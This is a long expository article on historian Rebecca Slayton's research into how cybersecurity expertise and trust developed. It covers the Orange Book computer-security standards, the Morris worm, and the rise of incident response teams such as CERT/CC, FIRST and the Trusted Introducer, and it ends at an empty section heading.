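# Rebecca Slayton's research on the history of cybersecurity expertise

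## What Slayton's project asks and how it developed, 2015 to 2026

Rebecca Slayton is a historian of science and technology at Cornell University. Since about 2015 she has studied how cybersecurity, the work of protecting computers and networks from attack, became a field of expertise. Her discipline is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make, trust and use scientific and technical knowledge. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project for five years. The project has produced articles on government rules for secure computers, the teams that respond to attacks and the certification of hackers, as well as a book, *Shadowing Cybersecurity*, that is not yet published.

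### The puzzle of unprovable security

Slayton presented the book at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in January 2023. The abstract, in CISAC's *Shadowing Cybersecurity* (2023), contrasts cybersecurity with other kinds of engineering. A missile hits its target with a particular probability and computer chips fail at a known rate, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for security. If skilled testers fail to break into a computer, the owner learns only that they found no way in with the methods and time they had, and someone else may still find one.

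Testers who break into a system prove that it is insecure, so security experts often show their skill by demonstrating insecurity. Slayton finds this odd. Talking to the former *New York Times* reporter John Markoff in *The Shadow of Cybersecurity Expertise*, a Human Centered podcast interview, she compared it to a doctor who offers to prove her competence by breaking the patient's arm. The industry also profits from its own failures, since every breach sends more customers looking for protection. She said the only promise these experts will make is that anyone who wants to break in badly enough will succeed. This raises the question of why anyone trusts them.

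The contrast with missiles is less clear than it appears in the abstract. In the same interview, Slayton said that people have long disputed how anyone knows a nuclear missile will hit its target, and that this doubt is one reason the arsenals grew so large, because planners who were unsure of a hit built more missiles. Cybersecurity is therefore not alone in lacking a fully realistic test. Its particular difficulty, compared with testing a chip, is that an attacker searches for the one condition the makers forgot to test.

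### From missile defense to computer security

Slayton became interested in the question through her work with lasers. While completing a doctorate in physical chemistry at Harvard in 2002, she spent most of her laboratory time getting unreliable equipment to work, yet her friends imagined the laser as a weapon that could destroy the earth. This mismatch made her curious about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to stop nuclear missiles with advanced technology, and an NSF fellowship paid for her to retrain in STS and study it. She widened the study into a history of missile defense, which became her first book, *Arguments that Count* (2013). Physicists in those debates appealed to laws of nature, arguing that geometry and the horizon would limit what a laser could hit even if every device worked perfectly. Computer scientists argued that software never works properly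 the first time, that programmers find the errors only through realistic use, and that no one can hold a trial nuclear war. Anyone who knew Murphy's law could follow this argument, but because it rested on fallible engineering, opponents could reply that better engineers would do better. Slayton wanted to explain why the computer scientists' arguments counted for so much less than the physicists'.

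Security experts have the same problem, since they too talk about fallible technology and cannot appeal to laws of nature. Slayton drew the connection in a chapter on US military cyber experts for *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets. Soldiers can predict fairly reliably what a bomb will do because of physical laws and years of testing, but the effects of a cyberattack depend on what she calls the "arbitrary complexity" of information systems, meaning the ad hoc ways people have designed and connected them.

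The new project began with two small pilot grants in 2014, listed in Slayton's (2015) curriculum vitae: $4,000 from a computing society for a history of security metrics and $8,910 from Cornell for a study called "Organizing Risk Management". In the same years she was writing an article on the cyber offense-defense balance, published in 2017. She estimated in it that Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant, probably cost the attackers more than the defenders.

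### The NSF award

In July 2015 Slayton applied for an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers. NSF award 1553069, "Enacting Cybersecurity Expertise", ran from July 2016 to June 2021. The abstract, in *CAREER* on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, sets out three scales of analysis, from smallest to largest: individuals and small groups, institutions such as corporations and standards bodies, and the international political and economic order.

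Slayton chose the electric power sector as her example of a critical infrastructure. It suits the question because the engineers who run a grid and the specialists who protect computer networks come from different professional cultures and may disagree about what counts as a risk. She planned to observe practitioners at work and interview them using a loose set of questions. She also promised practical results, including best practices for infrastructure companies that want to include network security in their wider risk management.

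In the one-page slide *Enacting Cybersecurity Expertise* (2015), Slayton notes that no system is perfectly secure and that nobody can prove intruders have not already breached it, and asks, "so how is credible expertise created?" She proposes that skilled workers create it by defining risks and making them visible, demonstrating what their technology can do, and building institutions that extend expertise to people who have never met the expert.

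It is unclear when Slayton wrote this. The slide has the header of a November 2015 meeting, eight months before the award began, but CPS-VO's *Enacting Cybersecurity Expertise* (2022) lists it under a 2022 meeting of a different NSF programme. Somebody may have reused an old template. If the text dates from 2015, Slayton had the central idea of the later book, that experts win trust by making risks visible, before the funded research started. If it dates from 2022, the idea could just as well have come from that research.

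The project also earned her a Presidential Early Career Award, the US government's highest honor for early-career researchers. NSF's *Rebecca Slayton* lists the award under 2017, while CISAC's biography, *Rebecca Slayton*, gives 2019. The dates probably differ because of a backlog. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers earn Presidential Early Career Awards* (2019), the White House named 314 winners in 2019 and had last given the award in 2016, so NSF may be using the year of nomination.

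### What a vulnerability is

In technical usage, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owners did not intend, such as a programming error that lets a stranger read a customer database or a password that nobody ever changed. Slayton uses the word more broadly. In an April interview with the historian Zachary Loeb for the Mitchell Center (2023), she described vulnerability as depending on how well a person or society can adapt as well as on weak spots in the technology, and as changing when new technologies arrive. On this view, if two hospitals run the same flawed program but only one has staff to install the fix and paper records to fall back on, that hospital is less vulnerable.

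Slayton told Markoff that she had gone to Stanford for her 2022–23 fellowship to write her book, but for a while she found herself asking instead how different disciplines think about vulnerability.

Her chapter in the volume edited by Chesney and colleagues has evidence for the wider sense. In 1999 Air Force investigators reviewed the previous year's root intrusions, in which the intruder gains full control of a machine. Most had happened because people had not followed security policies or acted on warnings from the emergency response teams. The investigators could definitively call only 13 percent unpreventable. Most of the flaws were already known, but the Air Force lacked the training and routine to deal with them.

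The broader definition makes security harder to measure, because testers can find and count flaws in software but there is no agreed way to measure a society's capacity to adapt. It also weakens hackers' claim to authority, since someone brilliant at finding programming errors may know very little about how a power company trains its staff.

### Documents, interviews and the corporate gap

Slayton told Markoff that she started out in the social sciences wanting to quantify things, but moved toward historical narrative as her doubts about numbers grew. Secrecy has hindered her research less than one might expect, because much of it concerns public policy debates, which leave public records. The government has also declassified or released many older documents, others have leaked, and researchers can request records under the Freedom of Information Act.

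Companies are harder to study than government agencies because they keep poor records and no law obliges them to let a historian see how they reached a decision. Slayton has therefore found it easier to write about the Defense Department, and even the National Security Agency (NSA), than about the firms that make and sell security products.

The imbalance is serious for this subject because cybersecurity is largely a commercial business, and the puzzle about trust is greatest where somebody is selling protection. Interviews can fill part of the gap, but people who built careers in the industry have reasons to remember its past favorably. Any claims Slayton makes about how corporate experts won credibility probably rest on thinner records than her claims about military experts.

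### "Shadowing", and a book still in progress

Slayton has described the book in several ways. An older version of CISAC's *Rebecca Slayton*, from before her Stanford fellowship, describes it as examining "the emergence of cybersecurity expertise through the interplay of innovation and repair". Her military chapter helps explain the phrase. New technology keeps creating weaknesses, and other people then have to patch software, strengthen passwords and train users. The armed forces gave that repair work less prestige than hunting intruders or attacking an enemy's networks. One Air Force lieutenant insisted that installing a supplier's patches "is not defense; it is maintenance". When the Army set up a cyber branch in 2014, it assigned attack and active defense to the branch's commissioned officers and network upkeep to lower ranks in another branch.

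By that stage the power grid had become a separate, third project under the same NSF award, on the tensions in making a grid sustainable, reliable and secure at the same time. The newest biography does not mention this project.

By January 2023 Slayton had a working hypothesis, according to the abstract for her CISAC talk, that experts established themselves as authorities by developing ways of making risks "visible and apparently controllable". She called this process shadowing cybersecurity. She also asked what reliance on a multinational security industry means for national sovereignty, and she presented the talk as early findings.

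A military exercise in her chapter shows how the process might work. In June 1997, an NSA team of about 25 people attacked the Defense Department's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team broke into the computers of the US Pacific Command and the National Military Command Center, among others, and was so successful that the exercise, planned for two weeks, ended after four days. The break-in made a risk visible, and officials then discovered that nobody was in charge of defending the networks. They created a small joint task force to do it, which made the risk look manageable.

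But the episode also gives some reason to doubt that visibility is the whole explanation. The task force's first commander, the fighter pilot John Campbell, recalled that for any credibility with combat commanders "you had to have operational people". The plan was to staff it mostly with pilots and other traditional fighters, who had earned their standing elsewhere and would rely on another agency for technical knowledge. Demonstrating the danger got the Pentagon's attention, but a combat background seems to have mattered at least as much in deciding whom it trusted to address the problem.

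Later descriptions of the book change its emphasis again. Georgia Tech's *Certifying Cybersecurity Experts* (2025), a notice posted that January for one of Slayton's talks, gave the book's subject as how credible expertise "has been historically institutionalized", which emphasizes organizations and omits the shadows. Her CISAC biography, as it stood in April 2026, mentions them again. It argues that efforts to establish expertise in companies, governments and non-governmental bodies produced differing and sometimes conflicting practices, but that all the experts face intelligent adversaries and the impossibility of proof. It adds that they win trust by revealing dangers and weak points while admitting that others "always remain in the shadows".

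The 2023 hypothesis and the 2026 summary differ slightly. In the hypothesis, experts win trust because the risks they reveal appear controllable. In the summary, the admission of ignorance replaces control. An expert who says "I found these ten holes and can close them" is offering reassurance. If she adds that there are certainly others, she is also protecting herself from blame for the next breach, and perhaps giving the client a reason to keep paying. Whether the reassurance or the admission does more to create trust is a historical question that can't be settled in a one-paragraph summary.

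It is also unclear when the book will appear. A note in *Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke's 2020 article on response teams, already mentioned that Slayton was writing it. The narrator of the Markoff interview, which Human Centered released in January 2024, called the work "soon to be released in book form". More than two years later, CISAC still listed it as her current project, and no publisher seems to have announced it. Until it appears, readers can judge its thesis only from talks and summaries, but the project's articles set out their evidence in full. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists two articles from the main years of the research, *Trusting Infrastructure* and *Governing Uncertainty or Uncertain Governance?* (2021), which is about information security and the difficulty of cutting ties with those who undermine it.

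## US government efforts to secure computers, and the difficulty of cutting ties

In her 2021 article *Governing Uncertainty or Uncertain Governance?*, Slayton asks what it means to govern a technology that nobody fully controls. She draws on actor-network theory, a branch of STS that treats people, organizations and technologies alike as members of networks. In this theory, an agency that wants secure computers has to "enroll" others, or bring them into a shared agenda. It needs manufacturers to build the machines, buyers to ask for them, testers to check them, and the machines to work as their designers expect.

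According to the abstract of Slayton's article, networks that enroll allies govern uncertainty better when they can also "cut ties with those who seek to undermine that agenda". Suppose a hospital asks all its suppliers for secure equipment but keeps buying from one that ignores the request. That supplier has no reason to change, and the others may wonder why they bothered. The hospital would be in a much stronger position if it could stop buying from that supplier.

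Slayton places networks on a spectrum according to how well they can do this. At one end, which she calls "governing uncertainty", members don't know everything but can limit and manage what they don't know. At the other end, "uncertain governance", there are many rules, but it is unclear whether they have any effect.

### Risk management and the regime of insecurity

Most organizations govern information security through risk management. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and damaging each event would be, and spend their money on the largest risks. Slayton argues that in practice this attempt to govern uncertainty makes governance itself uncertain. She blames what she calls a regime of insecurity, in which information technologies have grown steadily more connected and therefore more vulnerable.

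The abstract only outlines this reasoning, but the missing steps are fairly easy to fill in. A company can inspect the machines it owns. Once it links them to suppliers, customers and the internet, its safety also depends on strangers, and its risk estimates go out of date whenever one of them installs something new. As these links increase the risk, the company also comes to rely on them for its daily business, so disconnecting anyone becomes harder and more expensive.

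In the Human Centered interview, Slayton rejected the common view that the internet's insecurity was an oversight. After a worm disrupted the network in 1988, she said, the Defense Department officials who managed its development knew that strict rules and limited access would make it safer. They decided against both because they wanted a network that could keep evolving.

*The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) provides some independent support for the link between connection and vulnerability. It describes how companies in the early 2000s relied on defensive perimeters around their networks. Growing and more varied traffic made the firewalls hard to maintain, and the machines inside were vulnerable too. The Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, responded by arguing for a security model without a perimeter. This suggests a third option besides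 managing risk on paper and cutting people off, which is to design systems on the assumption that untrusted people will be connected to them.

Slayton had already examined the origins of risk measurement in a 2015 article on security metrics. In the 1970s and 1980s, US regulators valued risk analysis because it seemed objective, while practitioners disputed the numbers it produced. She concluded that risk analysis was worth doing mainly when organizations learned something about themselves from it, and that many were tempted to treat it as a formality. The US government still recommends risk management. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is part of a series on fitting cybersecurity into an organization's wider management of risk.

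### The making of the Orange Book

The Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, are a good test of Slayton's argument. The government set a standard for secure computers and, as a very large customer, could in principle have refused to buy anything else. In the abstract, Slayton says only that she illustrates her argument with the history of US government efforts, so applying her terms to this program is an interpretation, and she might do it differently.

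In the 1960s, time-sharing let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. This created a security problem for the armed forces, which wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without clearance could also use. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that a panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported in 1972 that test teams had gotten around the controls of existing systems every time they tried. The panel estimated that being unable to mix users safely cost the Air Force $100 million a year. It recommended building systems around a security kernel, a small core that checks every request for data and is simple enough for people to analyze completely.

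At first the military paid research contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, commercial manufacturers would build products to meet them, and a government center would evaluate the results. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) judges that manufacturers found this more acceptable, or at least less unpopular, than building to government specifications.

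In Slayton's terms, Walker was trying to enroll the computer industry, so he needed an evaluator the industry could work with. The NSA was the obvious candidate, but it was used to telling contractors exactly what to make and swearing them to secrecy. Walker therefore proposed a center at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe how the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk over the proposal and threatened to go to the President, then offered to host a more open center inside the NSA. Inman had privately settled this compromise with Walker's boss beforehand. The center opened in 1981. Lipner dates the Orange Book to August 1983, while MacKenzie and Pottinger call the 1983 text a final draft and date the definitive version to 1985.

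### Classes, paperwork and disputes

The criteria sorted products into seven classes, from weakest to strongest.

| Class | Name | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Little or no protection |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Users decide who may see their files |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | As C1, with tighter controls and a record of users' actions |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Files carry secrecy labels, and the system enforces them whatever users want |
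| B2 | Structured Protection | The design follows a documented formal model of the security rules |
| B3 | Security Domains | The supplier also argues convincingly that the specification fits the model |
| A1 | Verified Design | The supplier backs that argument with formal proof, using approved software |

The important boundary is between classes C and B. A user with access to a secret file on a class C system can share it with anyone, but a class B system stops secret text from ending up in a file that an uncleared colleague can open. The center's staff thought of B1 as "training wheels" and expected manufacturers to move quickly through it to B2 and above, where the staff thought the real work was.

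Even A1 fell well short of proving a computer secure. The supplier had to show that the design matched the security model, but did not have to prove that the finished program matched the design. Two specialists in automated proof, Boyer and Moore, called this a travesty. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it, arguing that checking a design exposes flaws early and that a supplier would be several versions ahead by the time a full proof was finished. The official title referred to "trusted" systems, which the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) defines as systems that people believe to be secure.

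On paper, a supplier seeking a C2 or B1 rating had to provide only a user guide, an administrator manual, test records and a short account of the design. By the mid-1980s, according to Lipner, evaluators were demanding much fuller design documents because they said they could not otherwise understand the products. Companies hired people to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but did not help the programmers.

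The criteria were also interpreted in unexpected ways. A 1982 draft listed IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to the company's mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. In 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that control would slow the machine too much, but a competitor included it and received C2. Evaluators and suppliers argued over such points in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

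The program fell far short of governing uncertainty. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and understood each other's terms, but other people had to apply them. A manufacturer could therefore join the program in good faith without knowing what it had agreed to.

### Why buyers did not refuse

The obvious way to cut ties was to refuse to buy poorly rated products, but for most of the 1980s government buyers did not do so. In *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021), Slayton gives several reasons. The officials who bought computers usually did not know enough to specify security requirements. Evaluation was so slow and costly that even parts of the Defense Department avoided asking for high ratings. Buying was also scattered across the services, and by about 2000, 28 Navy commands were developing and running their own systems.

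MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in the market for highly secure products. These products took years to build and evaluate, so they were expensive and out of date by the time they went on sale. Government offices would announce strong security requirements, then waive them and buy something cheaper and newer, which kept sales low and unit prices high. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version.

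The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had a similar experience with a security kernel for its VAX computers. Engineers conceived it in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then customers were moving from time-sharing to workstations, and the product did not support Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in an office. Export controls would also have hampered sales abroad. DEC canceled it in 1990. The manager responsible was Steven Lipner, whose history of the Orange Book is the fullest insider account. He knows the costs first-hand, but he also had to defend the cancellation, which may incline him to blame weak demand for what happened.

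The government finally set a requirement in 1987, when a national security committee directed agencies handling national security information to use operating systems rated C2 or better by 1992. Evaluations rose, peaking two years after the deadline. According to figures in Lipner's history, suppliers completed 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, counting repeated evaluations of the same product. Only 15 of the 76 were at B2 or above.

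Slayton writes that evidence suggests the mandate raised security standards in the computer market, but that C2 was not a high level and buyers rarely asked for more. The National Academies' 1991 report *Computers at Risk* described a two-tier market in which rated systems went mainly to agencies that handled classified information and to their suppliers. Lipner agrees that C2 features became common but leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. Overall, he concludes that "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives".

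Slayton and Lipner differ more over how much power the government had. Slayton says it had substantial market power but lacked buyers who knew how to use it. Lipner says it was too small a market to change how companies built their products. The C2 rule does not settle this, because most manufacturers could meet it with their standard products. The government never tried a rule requiring B2, so nobody knows whether the industry would have complied or given up the government's business.

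A stricter rule might also have forced agencies to buy computers they could not use. Lipner cites a Navy experiment with secure email in which a system that followed the standard military security model was almost unusable. Banks, which might have enlarged the market, cared more about preventing people from altering records than about keeping them secret, and had no use for military secrecy labels. Slayton's phrase "seek to undermine" fits hostile suppliers better than these customers and manufacturers, who mostly cared more about other things than security. The Orange Book failed largely because of this indifference.

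Connections between computers also caused problems, as Slayton's argument would predict. Windows NT had a C2 rating in 1996, but MacKenzie and Pottinger note that the rating applied only to a standalone machine with its floppy drives disabled. By then the Defense Department had some 10,000 local networks. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* adds that the staff who ran military computers did not know how to build a secure network out of trusted parts.

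Buyers also could not learn much from a rating about how well a product would withstand attack. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better than others. In 1999 the Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book but at first still required heavy documentation. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. The government had by then certified products for three decades without being able to show that certification made them safer, which is close to what Slayton means by uncertain governance.

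### Mandatory standards and penalties

The electric grid has stricter rules. Under a 2005 law, an industry-led body drafts reliability standards for large power companies, including cybersecurity standards, and a federal regulator approves them or sends them back. Companies that break them can be fined. Slayton studied this sector in an article that CISAC lists as *Beyond regulatory capture: Coproducing expertise for critical infrastructure protection* (2017). Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the agency meant to supervise it. "Coproducing" suggests a more cooperative relationship, in which regulators and companies develop the necessary knowledge together.

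Cutting ties is also harder in the power grid, because a region cannot easily drop its only power company the way a government office can buy a different computer. Regulators therefore have to rely on fines and compulsory standards where they might otherwise exclude a company.

Makers of ordinary computers and software have faced much less pressure. Slayton told Markoff that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made hacking a crime, but that suppliers have never faced penalties for failing to provide better security. The act does favor suppliers, since Congress added a clause in 2001 that bars people from using it to sue over negligently designed hardware or software.

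Suppliers have occasionally faced legal action in the United States over bad security, usually because they misled someone about it, so "never" is too strong if it covers American law as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took action against the router makers ASUS and D-Link over poor security. Their settlements, in 2016 and 2019, required security programs and outside audits but imposed no fines. Also in 2019, Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had knowingly sold government agencies video surveillance software with a serious flaw. Those claims rested on a law against defrauding the government, so a private customer who bought the same software could not sue under that law.

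The European Union has gone further with the Cyber Resilience Act, which it adopted in 2024. The law covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must supply security updates after the sale. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using starts in September 2026, and most other requirements apply from December 2027. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which lets Europe cut ties without relying on thousands of separate buyers to do so. It will be some time before it is clear how firmly governments use this power.

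### The Kaspersky ban

In 2024 the United States completely cut off Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to work. American civilian agencies had been under orders to remove the software since 2017. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales to anyone in the United States from July, and software updates from the end of September. The department reasoned that the Russian government could compel the company to hand over data or misuse its software's access to computers. Kaspersky denied being a threat and said the department had acted on theoretical concerns without properly examining its products.

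The ban was far easier to carry out than strict enforcement of the Orange Book would have been. Customers had many other antivirus programs to choose from, whereas in the 1980s a refusal to buy unrated computers would have ruled out most of the market. The ban still led Kaspersky to close its American business, and its customers had to switch programs or keep one that would no longer receive updates to detect new threats. In September the company moved many of them to UltraAV, a product few had heard of. Some found that UltraAV had replaced Kaspersky on their computers without their permission.

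The ban reduced one uncertainty, because a Russian company lost its routine access to a large number of American computers. It is harder to say how much danger this removed, since the department acted on what Russia could make the company do, and nobody can count attacks that might have happened. Customers also went from a supplier with a long technical record to one they knew almost nothing about. The switch showed how much power any antivirus company has over its customers' machines, and the ban left all the other companies with that power.

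## Emergency response teams and the problem of trust, 1988 to 2005

The Orange Book was an attempt to build security into computers before anyone bought them. A second approach began in 1988, when network operators accepted that some attacks would succeed and organized teams to contain them and coordinate repairs. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke (2020) follow these incident response teams from their American beginnings to the early 2000s.

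Emergency response teams need to trust one another because attacks cross borders. A team in Hamburg may need to warn a team in Tokyo about a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and if the warning reaches the wrong person, it can be used to plan an attack. The Tokyo team also needs to know that the warning is genuine. A few dozen people who had all met could manage this informally, but by the mid-1990s there were too many teams for that.

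### The worm

On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The Internet was then mainly a research network of just over 60,000 computers. According to Kelty's *The Morris Worm*, Morris designed the program to go unnoticed, but a mistake caused it to make far more copies than he had estimated, and the copies overloaded the machines they reached.

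The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, investigated and described four ways the worm spread (GAO 1989). It exploited flaws in two common programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature called trusted hosts, which let people move between listed computers without typing a password. This feature was working as intended, and it let the worm spread quickly from one machine to others that trusted it. Denning (1989) concluded that groups of mutually trusting computers need careful control.

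Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected, partly because no organization had the job of counting. The usual figure of 6,000 apparently comes from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT, a proportion someone then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

University computer scientists did most of the repair work, and most sites were clean within two days. They e-mailed and telephoned people they knew, but still sometimes wondered whether a repair was another virus, or whether the person on the line was really from MIT. Sites without the right contacts or skills had more trouble. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had no expert in the affected operating system on site, received conflicting advice and struggled to tell which repair was reliable. Many sites disconnected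 from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news about repairs.

### CERT/CC and the decision to stay open

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the Internet, responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordinating Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Defense Department announced it on December 6, 1988, and the first call came that night. GAO dates the center to mid-November, probably because DARPA had decided to create it by then.

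Some of the first staff had no background in security. Georgia Killcrece, the manager's administrative assistant, saw colleagues answering the phones and passing technical questions to specialists, and decided she could do that too. She later became a leader in helping other teams get started. Because the person who answered might have no background in security, callers had to trust the center rather than that person's reputation. The center had no power to give orders. The National Research Council noted in 1991 that neither the center nor the other new American teams had yet faced an emergency as large as the worm.

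In the Human Centered interview, Slayton said that DARPA's managers chose to keep the network open, continuing research on security while relying on these teams to clean up after attacks. She cited no document for the decision, but GAO's report partly supports her. A DARPA official told GAO's investigators that decentralization had given the Internet the flexibility to grow and evolve. GAO also wrote that no available technical measure would fix the Internet's weaknesses while preserving the access researchers considered essential.

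So people in government understood the trade-off within months of the worm, but this does not show that DARPA's managers considered a locked-down network and rejected it. The official was explaining how the Internet had come to be run, and GAO found that no agency managed the whole of it, so DARPA probably could not have locked it down alone. Slayton and Clarke's article gives a slightly different explanation, that by 1988 the open standards were already built into machines and working habits and were hard to revise. The managers may well have preferred openness, but they also had few practical alternatives.

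### Security as maintenance

Slayton and Clarke argue that computer security needs continual maintenance as well as good design. Even well-designed systems are too complex to be free of errors, and every new program can add more. Suppliers also have weak incentives to prevent these errors. They call insecurity an "emergent" property of complex systems, meaning that it arises, unplanned, from the way many parts combine.

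Kelty disagrees about worms, saying that security researchers see the danger to the network as simply the danger to one computer multiplied by the number of computers affected. On this view, nothing mysterious needs explaining, and users and suppliers should just fix the faulty programs.

GAO's evidence suggests that getting flaws repaired is harder than it sounds. One large supplier had to prepare about 12 versions of each repair for its different machines, and it did not know who all its customers were. In late 1988 intruders entered several sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program, although the University of California, Berkeley, had sent out a repair in October. The research organization Mitre had installed the repair on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still waiting for another supplier's version. Kelty may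 be right that each flaw belongs to a particular program, but someone still has to find out who has the program and persuade them to repair it, and this was much of what response teams did.

### FIRST and the growth of the field

CERT/CC was meant to be one of many teams, each serving its own network. In 1989 a worm spread through computers linked by DECnet, a separate networking system. Scientists at different sites analyzed it independently, and small errors kept them from realizing they were all studying the same program. The next year CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a group to share information. Nine of the eleven members were US government agencies. The group became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. When the US government announced it in March 1993, 16 of its 21 teams were from the United States and five were from Europe.

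CERT/CC had a practical reason to help foreign teams, since hackers abroad were attacking American networks. A Danish team started in 1991 after two hackers tried to get into NASA's computers. In Australia, intruders used machines at three Brisbane universities to attack sites overseas, which put research funding at risk because NASA subsidized the country's network connection. The universities asked their government to pay for a response team. When it refused, they started one themselves in March 1993.

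AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) says that the team "had no authority to act, it just existed". The team spent a long time convincing people that they needed it, by helping sites with their problems and keeping in steady contact. It felt accepted once most directors of Australian university computer centers were contributing money. It also learned to check whom it was talking to, and recommended asking an organization's chief executive to name the person who should receive security information. The team gained credibility through help that its clients could judge for themselves, rather than through the break-ins by which many security experts prove their skill.

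Smith and Ingram also trace the Australian team, AusCERT, to the American model. Ingram managed AusCERT from 2002 to 2014, so their history is partly an insider's account too. They argue that the Australian government later invested too little in civilian security organizations and relied too much on military and intelligence agencies.

By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, with 42 from the United States, 13 from Europe, two from Australia, and one each from Israel and Mexico. Japanese and Korean teams joined only in 1998. The type of member had changed more than the nationality. Companies now made up 23 of the 59 members, more than either civilian government agencies or universities and research bodies.

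To join FIRST, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee. This let FIRST keep out teams it distrusted, which in Slayton's later terms is a way of cutting ties. But excluding a team was risky, because that team might be the only one able to stop an attack coming from its own country.

In 1997, a FIRST task force worried that commercial teams would hesitate to share information with competitors, or might have promised their clients secrecy. The fear seems to have faded, partly because several founders of university and government teams went into business. Don Stikvoort, who had helped start the Dutch academic team, left to found a consulting company in 1998, and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski left the German one for a private firm around the same time.

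### Written standards and the Melissa virus

Stikvoort and Kossakowski were also among those trying to write down how a good team behaves. In June 1998 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the Internet's technical standards, published RFC 2350. The group told teams to state publicly whom they served, on whose authority they acted and which incidents they handled, and to set up a secure way to communicate. That December CERT/CC published a handbook with advice on services and staff, in which it rated willingness to follow procedures as far more important than technical experience.

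These documents described what teams should promise, but a new team could publish an excellent policy and then ignore it. Slayton and Clarke argue that trust also required someone to check whether teams followed the rules, and confidence in whoever did the checking.

The Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, faster than any virus before it. CERT/CC took calls from countries including Sweden, Singapore and Qatar, and many teams republished its advice. But when FIRST asked its members how the virus had affected them, it took almost four days to collect the answers and produce a global summary. Kossakowski recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

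In June 1999, Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC used the Melissa episode to argue for a global infrastructure for incident response. They accepted that no single organization could win every nation's trust, so they proposed coordination among many. The response to Melissa is good evidence that coordination was slow and patchy, but weaker evidence that distrust was the cause. Countries without a response team had nobody to answer FIRST's questions, and Kossakowski and West-Brown also called for better funding and reporting methods.

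### EuroCERT and the Trusted Introducer

Europe had already tried a central coordinator. From 1997, TERENA, the association of European research networks, funded a pilot project called EuroCERT, run by the British academic network. Some teams found it too "top-down" and thought it competed with their own work. Some teams wanted it only to pass messages between them, while others expected it to help handle attacks. EuroCERT closed in September 1999, when its funding was about to expire and its main operator, Damir Rajnovic, left for the equipment maker Cisco.

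About a week later several teams met in Amsterdam and decided that their needs differed too much for a permanent center. They still wanted a way to judge newcomers. Kossakowski and Stikvoort designed one, the Trusted Introducer, which started in September 2000. It has two levels:

- A *listed* team is one that the service acknowledges as legitimate.
- An *accredited* team has also let the service check that it complies with accepted good practice. It pays a fee for the check and another each year.

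By the end of 2001 the service had listed 55 teams and accredited eight. By 2006 it had listed 92 and accredited 48, so teams evidently came to think accreditation was worth having. TERENA helped by paying the initial fees of national research networks.

The accreditation scheme depended on the personal trust it was supposed to supplement. Kossakowski and Stikvoort had helped write the standards and drafted the accreditation criteria. When TERENA invited bids to run the service, their two companies jointly submitted the only one, and they were still running the service in 2020. TERENA oversaw the service through a review board, but the arrangement probably worked because the established teams already knew both men. Stikvoort described accreditation as a "boundary condition" for trust, which people still had to build by working together.

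Training courses both taught incident responders and helped them get to know one another. European teams thought CERT/CC's course materials were too expensive to license, so they assembled their own and obtained European Commission funding for a program called TRANSITS, which began in 2002. The courses lasted two days instead of CERT/CC's three because many employers would not pay for a third. When participants asked for more time to get to know one another, the organizers added a social event on Friday night. Andrew Cormack, a leader of the British academic team who was closely involved in this work, estimates that at least half of Europe's incident responders have taken a TRANSITS course.

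### The Asia-Pacific network

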